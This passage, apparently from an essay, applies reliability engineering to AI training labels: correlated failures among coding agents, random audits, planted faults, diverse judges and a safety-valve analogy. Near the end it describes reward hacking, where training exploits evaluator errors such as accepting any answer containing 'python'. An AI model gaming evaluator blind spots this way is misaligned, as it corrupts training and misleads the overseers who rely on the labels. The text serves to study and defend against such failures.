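In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million random cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

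Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times per million cases, and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a typical group would have failed less than once in a million cases.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had considered and rejected this explanation for their own results, because they had refined the specification after an earlier experiment. Annotators may make the same errors for similar reasons, either because they share a misconception or because they all correctly follow the same flawed guideline.

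### Tests, planted faults and diverse checks

The counterpart of a proof test is an audit, in which someone who can establish the truth, however much effort that takes, rechecks a random sample of labels. The sample has to include confident labels, since checking only the doubtful ones would be like testing only the devices that had already raised an alarm.

In the 1,000-item example, 800 labels have no flag, and 60 of those are wrong because of the evaluator's misunderstanding. A random audit of 50 unflagged labels has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 60, and includes about four on average. If those errors all concern the same kind of proof, the developer has good reason to audit every label on that topic. Rare misunderstandings are harder to find. If only six of the 800 labels were wrong for this reason, the same audit would have only a 32% chance of including at least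 one.

Audit frequency matters for annotators as test frequency does for valves. Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 items a month and picks up a false rule. If the developer audits her work once a year, the rule will have affected about 6,000 labels on average by the time an audit finds it. With monthly audits, it will have affected about 500.

An audit that finds no errors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 error-free audited labels. For the margin of 1 in 10,000 that Christiano and colleagues used as an illustration, the number is about 30,000. Software engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish that life-critical software is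 reliable enough. To show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer would have to run it for more than 114,000 years, or divide that time among many computers.

Planting faults takes less work, because whoever plants them already knows where they are. Suppose a developer hides 40 flawed proofs among ordinary ones. The evaluator catches 30 of them and also rejects 60 naturally flawed proofs. If she catches three-quarters of both kinds, there were about 80 naturally flawed proofs, and she missed 20. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would measure reviewers in the same way, using errors hidden in research papers.

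The estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to notice as real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* cites evidence that traditional methods of planting faults in chips can miss fault scenarios that lead to silent errors. Planted flaws in proofs are limited in the same way as test questions with known answers, because a person who shares the evaluator's misconception won't think to plant an example of it.

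Diverse checks can catch faults that nobody anticipated. Knight and Leveson describe the system that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both designs respond to disagreement by stopping, without trying to work out which program is right.

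Developers can do the same by sending a specialist every item on which two judges disagree. For this to work, the judges should make different kinds of mistakes. For example, running a program against tests is likely to miss different errors than having a person read it. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out how components might fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance for diversity.

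### Where labels differ from valves

The 98% figure can't be carried over to labels. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures, such as a valve seizing at an unpredictable time, and leaves out systematic failures, such as design faults. An evaluator's blind spot is more like a design fault than a worn part, because the error remains when an annotator is replaced by another who holds the same false belief, whereas replacing a seized valve with a new one of the same design restores protection. The best evidence about such faults comes from experiments like Knight and Leveson's, which measured how often programs failed together but not how long a fault would stay hidden in use.

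A hidden fault in a valve does no harm unless an emergency happens before the next test, but a wrong label does damage when the developer trains on it. Correcting the label afterward doesn't undo the training, so the developer has to retrain the model without the wrong label, or at least train it further with the corrected one. An audit is therefore far more useful before training than after.

The largest difference is that emergencies don't depend on whether the valve works, since a seized valve doesn't cause the pressure in a tank to rise. Suppose an emergency happens once every ten years and the plant relies on the device in the table, which is unavailable about 0.45% of the time. The device will then be out of action during an emergency about once in 2,250 years.

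Now suppose a saboteur knows at once when the device has failed without raising an alarm and immediately causes an emergency. Every undetected failure then leads to an accident, so accidents happen about once in 114 years, 20 times as often as without the saboteur. Annual tests no longer help, because the accident comes before the test.

Training can act somewhat like the saboteur, though without intent, because it makes outputs more common wherever the evaluator wrongly rewards them. The size of this effect depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In Zhang's experiment with weak programming tests, the holes had little in common and the models didn't get better at exploiting them, so the ordinary calculation may be more accurate for such errors. The saboteur is the better model for an error such as accepting any answer that contains "python", and a developer would need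 to check during training rather than once a year.

Engineers can usually test a valve by closing it and watching what happens. Many training labels can't be tested this way. Given enough time, an auditor can settle whether a program runs correctly or a proof is valid. But for the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, such as assessing whether an argument about a future AI system's safety is sound, even the most expert auditor available may share the evaluator's mistake.

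With no proof test, the device in the table would be unavailable about 8% of the time over a 20-year life, nearly 20 times as much as with annual tests. Engineers can calculate that figure only if they know how often hidden failures occur, which they learn largely from tests and past breakdowns. A developer with no way to audit a class of labels doesn't know how often hidden errors occur in it. Reason saw a similar weakness in his own theory, which he thought would be of little value if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. He wanted general warning signs that investigators could measure beforehand and link to accidents across many kinds of system. For labels, the nearest candidates include heavy reliance on one shared guideline and a reward that keeps rising while a stronger judge's scores do not.
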